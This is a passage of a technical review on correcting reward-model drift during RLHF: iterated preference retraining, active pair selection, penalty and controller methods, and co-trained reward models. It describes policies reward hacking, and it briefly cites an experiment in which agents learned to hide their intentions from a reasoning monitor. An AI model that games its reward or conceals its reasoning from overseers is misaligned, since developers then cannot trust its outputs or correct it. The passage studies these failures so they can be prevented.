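The most direct way to correct a drifting reward model is to collect preferences on the policy's current outputs and retrain on them. Iterated training repeats this in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, people or another judge choose between them, developers retrain the reward model, and the policy trains against the new scores. Unlike the methods in the previous section, this adds information about what people want. If the original data contained no 300-word answers, a new round can supply some, and the reward model can learn that people dislike them.

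### Weekly rounds with crowdworkers

Bai and colleagues ran this cycle roughly once a week for about five weeks. They suspected their reward models failed on high-scoring responses because the training data contained few of them. A policy trained to maximize the score produces such responses, so they used their best current policy to collect the next comparisons. They mixed these with the existing data, then trained a new reward model and a new policy instead of updating the old ones.

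The final helpfulness data consisted of 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, 52,000 from a model that usually returned the best-scoring of 16 samples, and 22,000 from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The last reward model's accuracy fell across these groups, from 74% to 70% to 67%. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so this drop does not show that retraining failed.

Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, which limits what the reward model can learn from a new round of preferences. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by collecting data from several saved versions of the policy at once.

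Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds, but those policies had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two policies with identical training settings. One used the 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three groups. Crowdworkers again preferred the second, so the gain did not come only from the amount of data. But the newer labels may also have been better, because the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved.

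### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared different ways of running the cycle in the gold reward model set-up. Each round had four steps:

1. The policy from the previous round writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better one.
2. The researchers combine these comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or discard the earlier ones, and train a new reward model from the same base model.
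3. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
4. They choose a starting point for the policy and train it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the reward models 70 million, with some runs repeated at 160 million. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with eight random seeds per configuration, except for the version that restarted the policy and kept only the newest comparisons, which had four seeds. A very weak KL penalty of 0.0001 let the policies move hundreds of nats.

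In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence in every version that restarted the policy from the initial model. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

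#### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Average scores can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which influence policy training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores. They rescaled both sets to mean 0 and variance 1 and computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average of k(r, r′) + average of k(g, g′) − 2 · average of k(r, g)

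Here r and r′ are two different proxy scores, g and g′ are two different gold scores, and k is a function that is 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, the expected value is 0. In the experiments, MMD first fell as the policy's outputs came to resemble the reward model's training data, then rose at high KL divergence. It rose in every round, but fastest in the first.

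The measure has a serious weakness because it does not compare the two scores given to each response. If the scores are distributed symmetrically, a proxy that ranked every response in reverse order would have an MMD of 0. A low MMD therefore does not show that the reward model is accurate, although a rising one is still a warning.

#### Which comparisons to keep

Wolf and colleagues compared three training sets: all comparisons so far, only the newest 1,000, and 1,000 sampled equally from all rounds. Using all comparisons gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The equal sample did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone.

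Dataset size probably explains much of the advantage of keeping all the comparisons. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all of them had 4,000, while the others had 1,000 each. Gao and colleagues' reward models were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so extra data should matter a great deal at this scale. Comparing the two sets of 1,000 is a fairer test of whether old comparisons are still useful. Replacing three quarters of the newest data with older data did no harm, perhaps because each new policy restarted from the initial model and produced the same kinds of output again.

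#### How to combine reward models

Developers can combine the reward models from successive rounds instead of pooling the data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters to form a single model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters did not clearly beat using the latest model alone. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score worked substantially better, and both came close to pooling all the data. But both methods require running every past reward model on every response, so policy training takes more compute with each round.

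#### Where to restart the policy

The policy can restart from the initial model, continue from its latest version, or start in between. For the last option, Wolf and colleagues interpolated the parameters:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous trained policy

where η is between 0 and 1. Restarting from the initial model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from their latest version overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Their outputs had also become less varied, which left less for further training to work with. Interpolation improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward models, but it could not rescue the runs that had overoptimized badly.

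A better reward model therefore does not necessarily repair a policy that an earlier one has damaged. Restarting the policy removes the damage but also discards useful learning. Ackermann and colleagues continued from the current policy after each stage and got better results than ordinary training. Their stages were fairly short and true reward was still rising, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained well past its peak in the first round. Continuing is probably reasonable if developers stop each round before quality falls.

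### Keeping or discarding old comparisons

Streaming systems often discard old data after a drift alarm, as ADWIN does. This makes sense under concept change, when the old labels no longer match the current rule. Under covariate shift the old labels are still correct, so discarding them only makes the dataset smaller.

When Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model only on the newest preferences, it did worse than when they trained it on all of them. Using only the newest preferences is like running a streaming system whose drift detector raises an alarm every round. But the gold model was fixed, so the experiment can't show which choice would be better if people's standards had changed.

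Old data can also stop the cycle from overshooting when the reward model is too simple. In the earlier length example, quality is 4x − x², with x in hundreds of words, and the reward model is a straight line. Suppose the starting policy's response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 50, and the KL penalty has β = 0.5. If the line has slope c, the optimal policy's responses average 100 + 50c words.

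A line fitted to the starting policy's responses has slope 2, so the first round ends at 200 words. A line fitted only to the new responses has slope 0, so a policy restarted from the initial model stays at 100 words. The next round repeats the first, and the policy alternates between 100 and 200 words forever. A line fitted to both sets of responses has slope 1, which gives 150 words, and later rounds stay there. This length also gives the best trade-off between quality and the KL penalty.

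With a weaker penalty, the swings in the newest-only version would grow. Wolf and colleagues connect iterated training to a general theory of models that influence their own data. In that theory, a reward model is stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge to a stable reward model under certain conditions, one of which is that small changes in the reward model have a limited effect on the policy's outputs. PPO generally does not satisfy that condition, so the guarantee does not apply.

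*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) found that keeping old data helped in a simulation too. A policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where true quality had a single peak, and a small neural network learned to predict quality from five new points per round. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy approached the peak and then moved away. Training the network on the newest 1, 50 or 500 points did not reliably prevent this, but training on the full history brought the policy close to the peak. A much larger network largely solved the problem with only 50 points, which suggests that the small network's limited capacity was part of the cause.

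The researchers explain that by the time retraining corrects one region of overrated responses, the policy has already moved to another. They propose changing the policy's objective to account for its effect on the reward model's next training set. Their method measures how the latest reward model update changed a response's score relative to a reference response. If the update lowered the relative score, the response was probably overrated, so it receives an extra penalty.

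Gauthier and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, a language model judge preferred the corrected policy's answer 242 times and the ordinary one's 201 times, with 374 ties. A version with access to the simulated preference source won 440 to 256. That source was a frozen copy of the starting model, which scored text by the probability it assigned to that text. The correction may therefore have helped partly by keeping the policy near its starting point. The experiment does not establish that the correction would work with human preferences.

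### When people's standards change too

Real projects can combine covariate shift with concept change. In Bai and colleagues' project, the first group of roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, so replacing even a few of them could have changed the average standard. In a later comparison of models, the ratings were closer together than in a similar earlier one. Bai and colleagues mainly attribute this to a different sampling method, but also suggest that the workers' expectations changed after they spent time with better models.

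Models can also influence what people like. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) notes that users' preferences may drift toward traits that models already have. If users grow fond of flattery because a policy flatters them, retraining on their new preferences would reinforce the flattery. Developers can detect such a change statistically, but they still have to decide whether the reward model should follow it.

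If developers do want to follow the new standard, how much should the old labels count? Suppose they want to estimate how often people prefer an answer with a list, using 10,000 old labels and 500 new ones. Let b be the change in that percentage and a the total weight on the old labels. The mean squared error is

(1 − a)² · v/500 + a² · (v/10,000 + b²)

where v is the variance of one label, about 0.25 when opinion is evenly split. The error is smallest at

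a = (v/500) / (v/500 + v/10,000 + b²)

| Change in standards | Best weight on old labels | Error at best weight | Error if all labels count equally | Error from new labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 points | 54% | 1.5 points | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 points | 5% | 2.2 points | 9.5 points | 2.2 points |

Without concept change, discarding the old labels more than quadruples the error. After a 10-point change, treating all labels equally is much worse than discarding the old ones. For changes between these two, giving the old labels a reduced weight is better than either discarding them or treating all labels equally.

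To estimate b, developers can have current annotators rejudge a random sample of old pairs and check whether the new judgments shift consistently in one direction, such as against flattering responses.

Relabelling makes better use of the data if the change affects only some pairs. If flattery appears in 5% of 60,000 old comparisons, developers can collect 3,000 new labels and keep the other 57,000. They could then apply importance weights, as Ackermann and colleagues do. Relabelling should come first because the weights could otherwise emphasize the pairs whose labels are wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination on a reward model.

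### Choosing which pairs to label

New labels help most if they cover responses that the policy is likely to write next. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, express this as a bound for learning from a fixed dataset of n comparisons. The resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to

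√(C/n)

where C compares the possible prediction errors on the best policy's responses with those on the dataset. If the data cover those responses 100 times less well by this measure, the same bound requires 100 times as many comparisons. Ye and colleagues expect C to be enormous for language models. In Bai and colleagues' training runs, the average ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the initial one exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. This is their main argument for collecting comparisons during training.

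The instructions to annotators also affect coverage. For harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and choose the more harmful of two. This steered conversations toward bad responses, so the data had few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Policies learned to give the same exaggerated answer to every sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More rounds with the same instructions would probably not have fixed this. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers choose the best response instead of the more harmful one.

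#### Exploration

Exploration means deliberately collecting responses that the current policy would not usually produce or that the reward model is uncertain about. In Ye and colleagues' theoretical algorithm, one response in each pair comes from the main policy and the other from a second policy chosen to make the comparison as informative as possible. Their practical version samples four responses and uses a tournament to pick the best one as the second response. Their preference model takes both responses as input together. In each of three rounds, they retrained it on all past comparisons and restarted the policy from its initial version.

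The final policy beat one trained on a fixed dataset in 78% of comparisons by the simulated judge. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the fixed-dataset policy. These results support collecting data online, but they don't show how much exploration contributed, because Ye and colleagues did not run the same rounds with two ordinary samples. The tournament also relied on the simulated judge. Finding the best of four responses takes three comparisons, which would add to the cost with human annotators.

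#### Active selection

Active selection means labeling only the most informative pairs in a pool of candidates. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends pairs with nearly equal rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information a label provides about the reward difference is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person prefers the first response. This is 0.25 when the rewards are equal, 0.20 when they differ by 1 and 0.02 when they differ by 4.

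The calculation uses the true difference, but developers know only the reward model's estimate. If a policy has found an exploit, the reward model may score a bad response 4 points above a good one. A rule that selects near-ties would skip this pair, even though its label would be the most useful. The stratified sampling described earlier would still include such pairs.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection with online direct preference optimization on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their method chose the prompts on which the policy's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. It gave little or no improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that samples from the current policy are already informative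 enough.

The method did help prevent collapse in one weak model. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, with large differences between seeds. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and did not train a separate reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence about retraining one.

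*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its algorithm trains a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and updates the reward model after every 64 simulated choices. It uses an ensemble of output networks to estimate the reward model's uncertainty, and uses that estimate to select which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 choices between the starting policy's outputs. The measured gain is about tenfold, but the researchers extrapolate that it would reach a thousandfold, with a million choices matching a billion.

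The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Oh and colleagues used the current policy's outputs in both arms, so their comparison isolates the effect of the choice of pairs. The tenfold gain that Asghari and colleagues report also includes the benefit of labelling current outputs and of changes to policy training. They used a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both to label the data and to evaluate the policy, so human judges might see a different gain.

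Other methods estimate uncertainty during data collection or policy training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running estimate of response quality to choose the next pairs, while *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) looks for comparisons that most reduce uncertainty about rewards. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a stronger judge and uses the verdicts immediately to train the policy. It does not add them to the reward model's training data, though that would be a natural extension.

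### Forgetting in incremental updates

Refitting a reward model on all past comparisons takes a lot of computation when rounds are frequent. Asghari and colleagues also tested a periodic method that refits the reward model and retrains the policy from their initial parameters after every 25,600 comparisons. With 200,000 comparisons in total, this takes about eight refits, which together process around 4.5 times as many comparisons as a single pass. Refitting after every 64 comparisons would process about 1,560 times as many as a single pass. Their online algorithm avoids this by adjusting the existing reward model after each batch.

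An incremental update can cause forgetting, a loss of accuracy on older kinds of input. Training on the new comparisons changes parameters that the reward model also uses to score old responses, and if the update includes no old comparisons, no term in the loss preserves the old rankings. The policy could then return to an exploit that the reward model had learned to score low. Forgetting is particularly risky if policy training restarts, because the policy will again produce the kinds of output it produced early on.

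Direct evidence on forgetting in reward models is scarce. Gauthier and colleagues updated their network continuously, which worked well with the full history but not with short memories. Forgetting could explain this, but so could the smaller amount of data that short memories provided at each update. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the policy's training signal, which suggests that forgetting in the reward model was not the main cause. Larger models may also be less affected, since Bai and colleagues cite evidence that catastrophic forgetting becomes much less severe as models grow.

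Replay, a common precaution against forgetting in machine learning, mixes a sample of old comparisons into each update. To check whether it works, developers can set aside some comparisons from every round and test the reward model on each set after an update. Forgetting shows up on fixed test sets, unlike drift in a frozen reward model. If accuracy falls on the first round's comparisons, the update needs more old data, unless people's standards have changed and the old labels are now wrong.

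## Adjusting the reward while training continues

Collecting a round of human preferences takes days or weeks, but a policy can adopt a new exploit within a few dozen training steps. Several methods therefore change the reward during the run, without waiting for annotators. Some use a language model that reads the policy's outputs, and others use the structure of the preference scores or tasks with checkable answers.

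### Penalties for exploits as they appear

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the reward model as it is and subtract penalties from its score. In their method, Dynalize, the reward for a response is

reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of active penalties the response triggers)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5. Every five training steps, a large language model called the proposer looks for bad patterns that the reward model seems to favor. It reads 32 of the 512 outputs from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and the penalties already active. Each output has a label showing whether it scored above or below the average for its prompt. The proposer concentrates on those above average, because they are the ones that training reinforces. It describes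 each pattern in a sentence or two, precisely enough for a judge to recognize it in a single response.

The active penalties form a list called the penalty buffer. A new penalty enters only if the proposer found examples of the behavior under at least two prompts and a second check finds that no active penalty already covers it. At most one penalty enters at a time. The buffer drops a penalty once none of the sampled outputs triggers it, and the penalty can return if the behavior does. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every output against the whole buffer. The proposer runs in the background, so it does not delay training, but the judge adds computation for every output.

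Because Bradley–Terry scores are on a log-odds scale, the size of the penalty corresponds to a win rate. A penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage of a pattern that, according to the reward model, would win 62% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses. If a pattern raises the score by more than 0.5, using it still increases the reward.

Dynalize is also better at finding common patterns than rare ones. If a pattern occurs independently in 5% of outputs, the sample has a 47% chance of containing it under two or more prompts. The chance rises to 99% for a pattern in 20% of outputs and falls to 4% for a pattern in 1%. A rare but harmful exploit would probably go unnoticed for a long time.

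The penalty can also come too late. The training algorithm compares each output's reward with the average reward of the 16 outputs for the same prompt. If all 16 contain the pattern, the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount and has no effect. If only one output avoids the pattern, it gains 0.47 points relative to the average, and training makes it more likely.

*AMARIS* (2026) describes a related system for rewards based on written criteria. A language model checks individual outputs for signs of reward hacking and decides whether the criteria need a "patch" to close a loophole or an "upgrade" to raise the standard.

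#### Results in counseling and creative writing

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counseling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. They evaluated the policy on MindEval, in which one language model plays 50 patients and another rates the conversations from 1 to 6. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, which they scored from 0 to 100 using the EQ-Bench benchmark. The table shows the score of each run's best checkpoint and the run's average score over the checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

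| Reward | MindEval, best | MindEval, end | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The reward model scored the worse policy higher in both tasks. At the end of training, the ordinary counseling policy averaged 1.00 and the Dynalize policy 0.92. In creative writing, the scores were 12.19 and 10.93. The final Dynalize policy was also better than the ordinary run's best checkpoint, so stopping the ordinary run at the right moment would not have matched it.

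About half of the final difference in counseling comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. The ordinary policy scored 2.52 on this criterion and the Dynalize policy scored 3.66, while their scores for clinical accuracy were closer, at 3.54 and 3.73. The larger gap makes sense because many of the penalties target formulaic writing. The same language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, which could have favored Dynalize. But when two other models judged the same conversations, the final differences were 0.46 and 0.64, no smaller than the original 0.45. Clinicians have not rated the conversations, and each result comes from a single run.

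A single exploit can spread to most of a policy's outputs. In the ordinary counseling run, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. It rose the same way under Dynalize until a penalty for such openings entered the buffer. In creative writing, almost all of the ordinary policy's final stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The patterns also appeared in the policy's reasoning before its answer, even though the reward model does not score that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts mentioning r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum where the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

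Baldo and colleagues then checked the final counseling policies against all 20 penalties the proposer had written. The ordinary policy's replies triggered more than four penalties on average, almost three times as many as at the start of training. Dynalize's replies triggered fewer than two, so it seems to have kept the penalized patterns close to their original frequency without eliminating them.

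The penalties can also overlap despite the check for duplicates. Four of the 20 concern overlong explanations of how an exercise or technique works. If all four were active, a reply could lose 2 points for a single explanation, even though some patients might find it helpful.

Longer conversations did not prevent the problem. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model received the earlier replies as input, so it could have detected when every reply began the same way. MindEval scores still rose and then fell when the policy was trained on the reward model alone, but they stayed high with Dynalize.

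### Retraining against the discovered exploits

Dynalize also produces a list of exploits, along with outputs that do and don't contain them, which can be used to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues used these to test whether retraining would solve the problem in counseling. They built pairs from at least eight outputs per prompt. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model, while the rejected response triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model.

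The reward model's accuracy on its test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy trained on the new reward model alone, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. As before, adding Dynalize gave a better policy. In that run the proposer wrote 15 penalties, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20. They conclude that a policy will probably find new exploits after developers correct the known ones, so penalties are needed during training.

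The lists overlap more than this description suggests. At least six of the 15 items closely match earlier penalties, including those for restating the patient's words before a question and for offering a menu of possible answers. "Stacked multi-part questions" has the same title in both lists. Retraining may therefore not have removed some of the biases it targeted. Some of the overlap could also come from the proposer's instructions, which list stacked questions, inflated length and formulaic openings as typical patterns.

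Other penalties were new, such as one for ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." Many of the original penalties were for long-winded replies, so the preferred responses in the new pairs were probably shorter than the rejected ones. The new reward model may have learned from these pairs to overvalue brevity.

The test is good evidence that a single round of correcting known exploits does not make a reward model safe to optimize. It is much weaker evidence about retraining on fresh human preferences, because people did not judge the new pairs. A language model identified the bad patterns, and the old reward model's scores helped select the preferred responses. The new pairs can therefore pass on any of the old reward model's errors that no penalty covers, as pseudo-labels can.

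The experiment also covered one reward model, one task and one round of retraining, so it does not show what repeated rounds would achieve.

The test accuracy is weak evidence of whether the correction worked, because the test pairs were not designed around the exploits. A more informative test would use new pairs in which only one response contains a discovered pattern. *Reward Engine* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, includes a check of this kind, which tests a reward on counterexamples before use. It accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the accumulated earlier cases correctly. The system then freezes the reward during use, so an exploit that the counterexamples missed would remain available until the next revision.

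### Rebalancing the parts of a preference score

A single score does not show which quality the policy is improving. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that compares responses in three separate ways and monitors the balance between them. The model places each response at a point in each of three planes, called preference subspaces. If responses i and j have coordinates (aᵢ, bᵢ) and (aⱼ, bⱼ) in one plane, that subspace's comparison is

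s = bᵢaⱼ − aᵢbⱼ

A positive value favors response i, and swapping the responses reverses the sign. Training determines what each of the three subspaces represents. Umer and colleagues describe them as roughly helpfulness versus verbosity, factual accuracy versus fluency, and safety versus directness.

For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. A response's score in a subspace is the average of its comparisons with the other seven. The algorithm rescales the scores in each subspace to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then adds the three rescaled scores with equal weights. The rescaling prevents one subspace from dominating just because its numbers are larger.

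#### The drift controller

The controller looks at the scores before this rescaling. It computes each subspace's share α of the total variance between responses, and compares the current shares with those at the start of training:

D = Σ α_now · log(α_now / α_start)

D is the KL divergence between the two sets of variance shares. A policy that starts to exploit one subspace should produce responses that differ mainly in that subspace, so the subspace's share should rise, and D with it. The controller acts when D exceeds 0.2. If three subspaces each start with a third of the variance, one has to reach about 64% to trigger the controller, provided the other two remain equal.

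The controller then makes two changes:

- It multiplies each subspace's weight by √(α_start / α_now) and rescales the three weights so that they average 1.
- It raises the coefficient of the KL penalty by half, up to a limit of 0.2. The starting value is 0.01.

If the shares move from a third each to 70%, 15% and 15%, D rises to 0.28, so the controller lowers the first subspace's weight from 1 to 0.56 and raises the other two weights to 1.22. Once D falls to 0.2 or below, the weights and the penalty gradually return to their original values. The penalty can reach its limit after eight adjustments but takes about 300 steps to come back down, so a short disturbance can restrain the policy for a long time.

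#### Five epochs with and without the controller

Umer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy for five epochs (passes through the training prompts) with two sizes of preference model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
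| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

Without the controller, both policies peaked at epoch 2 and then declined steadily. With it, they stayed within about a point of their best results. For the larger preference model, the best result with the controller was only 0.9 points higher than the best without it. A developer could therefore have obtained almost as good a policy without the controller by stopping at epoch 2, but would have needed another measure of quality to know when to stop.

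The measured drift does not fully explain these results. After three epochs without the controller, D was 0.18 for the smaller preference model and 0.11 for the larger one, both below the 0.2 threshold, yet the policies trained with the controller were already 4.0 and 3.7 points ahead. D may have exceeded 0.2 temporarily, or some of the difference may be chance, since with the larger model the policy trained without the controller was 2 points ahead at epoch 2. By epoch 5, D had reached 0.27 in the larger model's run without the controller, and the 8.7-point difference in win rate is much harder to attribute to chance.

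Umer and colleagues did not test the new weights and the stronger KL penalty separately, so it is also unclear which change helped. The stronger penalty alone might have slowed the decline.

Over three epochs with the larger preference model, a controller threshold of 0.05 gave a win rate of 52.4%, slightly below the 52.8% without a controller. It can be appropriate for a policy to improve more in one subspace than in another, and a very sensitive controller works against that too. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 gave 55.2% and 55.6%, so the exact value matters less within that range.

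The variance shares can fail to reveal an exploit once it is widespread. If every response to a prompt is equally verbose, the verbosity subspace's share of the variance falls. The controller could then treat that subspace as neglected and increase its weight. Like Dynalize's penalties, the controller has to act while the policy's responses still differ.

The preference model has to stay frozen during training, because variance shares measured after retraining it can't be compared with the starting ones. To combine the controller with retraining, a developer would have to measure a new baseline after each retraining.

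### Training the reward model and the policy together

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update the reward model at every step of policy training. Their method is for mathematics problems with known answers, and the reward model sees the reference answer when it scores a response. Each step has four parts:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
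2. A rule-based answer checker picks out correct responses, and the algorithm selects one at random as the positive example.
3. Another language model rewrites that response so that it reaches a wrong answer. If the checker rejects the result, it becomes the negative example.
4. The policy trains on the scores, and the reward model trains to score the positive example above the negative one.

The method uses the checker's verdicts selectively because its acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. On a test set, 96% of the responses it accepted were correct. But it accepted only 63% of the correct responses, mainly because it could not parse answers in unusual formats, so 28% of the responses it rejected were correct. Using rejected responses directly as negative examples would have trained the reward model on many wrong labels.

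Hong and colleagues trained two small policies and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Answer checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The 38.9% appears to be an error, since the five benchmark results given for that policy average 29.2%. Either figure is a collapse. With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's rewards jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while its accuracy fell. With Cooper, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

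Updating the reward model clearly prevented the collapse in these experiments, but Cooper beat training with the answer checker alone by only half a point. A developer with a reliable checker would gain little from the extra complexity. Cooper would be more useful where a checker can confirm some good answers but misses too many others to serve as the reward.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark also stayed near 89.7% during the updates, which suggests that it did not forget its original task. This benchmark does not measure accuracy on the policy's current outputs. Cooper's negative examples are correct solutions rewritten to be wrong, so Cooper never directly marks the policy's own exploits as wrong, and the reward model has to learn to reject them from other kinds of mistakes.

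#### Kimi K2's critic

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) extends this approach to tasks without answer keys. Kimi K2 is a language model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, the model compares pairs of its own responses using written criteria. Some criteria describe general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of instructions.

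The critic first learns to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, the developers continually update it on the policy's current responses to tasks with verifiable results, such as mathematics and code. They expect that learning to recognize correct solutions will also improve the critic's judgement of open-ended responses. The updates also keep the critic trained on the policy's current way of writing, at least on the verifiable tasks.

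This transfer is plausible for skills that both kinds of task require, such as following an argument, but less so for matters of taste. An answer key can teach the critic that a confident proof is wrong, but not that a story is sentimental or a compliment excessive. The report's benchmark results are for the finished model, so they do not show how much the critic updates contributed. A direct test would compare the critic's verdicts on open-ended responses with human judgements before and after an update.

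### Shared errors and outside anchors

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that when an evaluator and a policy adapt to each other, they often converge on "shared blind spots", errors that neither can correct. As with ensembles of reward models, comparing two evaluators cannot reveal an error that both make. The policy can keep raising its reward by exploiting such an error, and the evaluators will still agree while quality falls.

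The survey offers this as part of a hypothesis, and the evidence it cites is mixed. In Wolf and colleagues' study of repeated retraining, the reward models' scores actually moved closer to the gold scores with each round. The survey also cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor that read coding agents' written reasoning was good at detecting reward hacking. When the monitor became part of the training signal, however, agents could learn to write reasoning that hid their intentions and continue to exploit the environment. The experiment shows that a policy can adapt to its evaluator, but not that the evaluator also moves toward the policy's errors.

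The best protection against drift is a source of information about quality that neither the policy nor the reward model can influence. The four methods differ greatly in how well they provide one.

| Method | Part of the reward that changes | Outside anchor | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynalize | Penalties | Another language model's view of bad patterns | Errors that model shares, and rare exploits |
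| General Preference Reinforcement Learning | Subspace weights and KL penalty | None during training | Errors within a subspace or common to all three |
| Cooper | Reward model | Answer checker and reference answers | Bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer |
| Kimi K2 | Critic | Verifiable tasks, plus criteria written by people | Errors specific to open-ended tasks |

Dynalize's anchor is broad but not very independent. The proposer can criticize any kind of writing, but it is a language model and may miss the same confidently stated falsehoods as the reward model. The judge comes from the same model family as the policy, but this is probably a smaller problem because the judge only checks for specific behaviors and does not rate overall quality.

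Umer and colleagues' controller receives no new information about quality during training. They acknowledge that their method cannot recover any aspect of quality that the preference model does not represent. For example, if the policy became less truthful in a way that none of the subspaces detects, the variance shares would not change.

Cooper has the most reliable reference for correcting its reward model, but it covers only final answers in mathematics. Kimi K2 uses similar references and relies on what its critic learns from them transferring to all other tasks. Its critic and policy are the same model, so an error in how that model evaluates writing would affect both the responses and the critic's judgments of them.

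A better evaluator does not help with qualities that the reward leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, with language models checking responses against written criteria. With weak checkers, much of the improvement disappeared when a panel of stronger models from other families applied the same kind of criteria. Stronger checkers greatly reduced this problem, but responses still became less accurate, concise and relevant as they became more complete, and judges working without the criteria rated their overall quality lower. The panel also consisted of language models, so it may have missed some of the same errors as the checkers.

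## When to retrain, pause or roll back

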